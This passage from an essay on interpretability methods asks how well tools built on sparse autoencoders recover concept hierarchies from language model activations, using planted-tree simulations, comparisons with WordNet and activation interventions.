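Each additional step reduces it by a factor of about 3.4. They proved that word vectors built from such numbers on a regular binary tree separate broad branches before narrow ones. In their example, the vectors first divide plants from animals, then birds from fish and flowers from trees.

To test the prediction, they sampled up to 5,000 binary trees of 15 words for each top word. They compared the theory with vectors from word2vec, an older method that learns from co-occurrence alone, and with Gemma 2B's unembeddings. Both sets of vectors matched the theory substantially better than shuffled words did. Vectors computed from the formula alone also reproduced Park and colleagues' near-90-degree angles under the 70% procedure.

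The geometry is therefore not evidence that Gemma has a special mechanism for "is a" relations. A hierarchy learned from co-occurrence is still in the model, so a tool that returns it is not mistaken. However, the co-occurrence count for a pair of concepts does not show which one is more general, because "dog" appears near "animal" exactly as often as "animal" appears near "dog".

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, examined this problem in mathematics, where definitions determine which concepts include others. For example, every abelian group is a group, although not every group is abelian. Gangloff computed a vector for each concept by averaging a model's activations over texts about it and subtracting the average over all concepts, then compared 520 pairs, each consisting of a mathematical structure and a more general one,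 in four language models.

The vectors reflected how closely two structures were related, but they identified the more general one in only 54–59% of pairs, which was within the margin of error of chance (50%) for every model. Simple word statistics from the same texts reflected relatedness at least as well and were no better at identifying the more general structure (47%).

The models did represent the missing information. A probe separated true statements of the form "x is a c" from near misses such as "S₃ is an abelian group" (S₃ is a group, but not an abelian one). In the larger of the two models tested, the probe ranked a true statement above a near miss about 98% of the time, even though it had not been trained on the structure in question. In questions about objects, averaging activations at the token that names the object also recovered much of this information.

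A tool that clusters average activations could group mathematical concepts well without finding which are more general, and it might group them equally well using only word counts. A planted test would not reveal this weakness if the generator makes the parent easy to recognise. Running the tool on word counts from the same texts is an easy additional control that would show how much of the tree it can recover without the network.

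### What agreement with WordNet can prove

If a tool's tree agrees with WordNet much better than shuffled trees do, the tool has found real structure. The disagreements are harder to interpret because they could come from the tool, the model or gaps in WordNet. If the tool makes few mistakes on data with a planted tree that closely resemble the model's activations, its mistakes probably don't explain a large disagreement with WordNet.

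A tool's agreement with the human taxonomy can also mislead. If the tool uses a second language model to name latents and arrange the names, it might reproduce that taxonomy regardless of what the first model had learned. Training a model on a deliberately different taxonomy would reveal this problem, because the tool would still return the usual categories.

### Planting a tree that resembles the real one

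Biologists can tailor a simulation to their data with the parametric bootstrap. It simulates many new data sets from a tree and a model estimated from the real data, whereas Felsenstein's bootstrap resamples the real characters. Biologists then apply the method they are testing to each simulated data set, which measures the method's error rate under conditions like those of the real study.

Simulation can also test a suspicious branch. If a method joins two species that sit on long branches, a biologist can simulate data on a tree that keeps the two species apart and count how often the method still joins them.

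A version for concept trees, offered here as a proposal, could work as follows:

1. Train an SAE on a real model's activations and run the tool to get a recovered tree.
2. Measure each latent's direction, firing rate and strength, and how often each pair of latents fires together.
3. Build a generator with these values and use the recovered tree as the planted tree.
4. Train a new SAE on the generated activations, run the tool again, and score the result.
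5. Repeat with other planted trees, and with no hierarchy.

SynthSAEBench's generator could incorporate most of these measurements. For instance, a measured overlap between two latents translates into a correlation between the normal draws that determine when they fire. Suppose two latents that are unrelated in the tree each fire on 10% of tokens and fire together on 3%, three times as often as independent latents would. Their draws need a correlation of about 0.46. For a parent and child, the tree already produces most of the overlap, so the correlation should supply only the rest. If the measured coverage is 0.93, the generator should let the child fire without its parent on 7% of the tokens where the child fires.

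The main weakness is that the measurements describe the SAE's latents rather than the model's features. If absorption keeps the SAE's dog latent from firing on poodles, the generator will plant a dog feature with the same gap, and a tool that reproduces the mistake will score well. Experimenters should therefore also plant versions in which the parent fires whenever any of its children does.

Researchers should also compare the simulated and real data on quantities they did not use to fit the generator, such as the new SAE's reconstruction error, the δ score and the number of latents with several parents. If the real graph has 900 extra parent links and the simulated one has 50, the generator is missing something important. A close match would be reassuring but not conclusive, because different hierarchies can produce similar totals.

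### Testing links in the real model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso intend their benchmark to complement tests on language models. They recommend developing SAEs on planted data and then validating the promising ones on real models. They argue that their results transfer to language models because the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen there, such as the near-equal performance of two leading SAE designs. These patterns support the benchmark's scores for single features, but none of them concerns the recovery of whole trees.

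Interventions can test a link in an ordinary model without a reference tree. Suppose a tool puts the poodle and beagle latents under a dog latent. An experimenter could add the dog latent's direction to the activations and measure the model's output. If the tool is right, words about dogs in general should become more likely, while the odds of poodle words against beagle words should stay about the same. Adding the poodle latent's direction should change those odds. Unlike distances between concepts, this asymmetry is evidence about which concept is the parent.

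In one such result, Park and colleagues report that adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed those of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. However, they made the change after the model's last layer, where its effect on any two words depends only on fixed vectors and is the same for every text. The result therefore follows from the geometry of those vectors and isn't evidence about how the model processes concepts. The effect also varied considerably across pairs of reptile and mammal words, with a standard deviation of 1.22.

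An intervention in an earlier layer is more informative because the rest of the network processes the change, but the evidence so far is weaker. Gangloff added the vector of a general concept while a model continued a text about a more specific one. In the smaller model, this raised the frequency of the general concept's name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.33. The effect appeared only within a narrow range of strengths, and another language model that compared the texts did not rate those with the added vector as more about the general concept. In *HiPACE*, parent and child directions had the same median effect on the parent category.

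A weak effect does not rule out a link, because a direction that identifies a concept well may have little influence on what the model writes. Gangloff found that the vectors for mathematical concepts were almost at right angles to the directions that most strongly promote the concepts' names.

Planted taxonomies could show how much weight to give such results. In models like those that Sobotka and colleagues trained, experimenters know which properties each category shares. They could intervene on correct and incorrect parents and count how often each passes, meaning that it produces the expected pattern. If correct parents passed 60% of the time and incorrect ones 5%, a pass in a comparable ordinary model would multiply the odds that a link is right by 12, while a failure would cut them by a little more than half.
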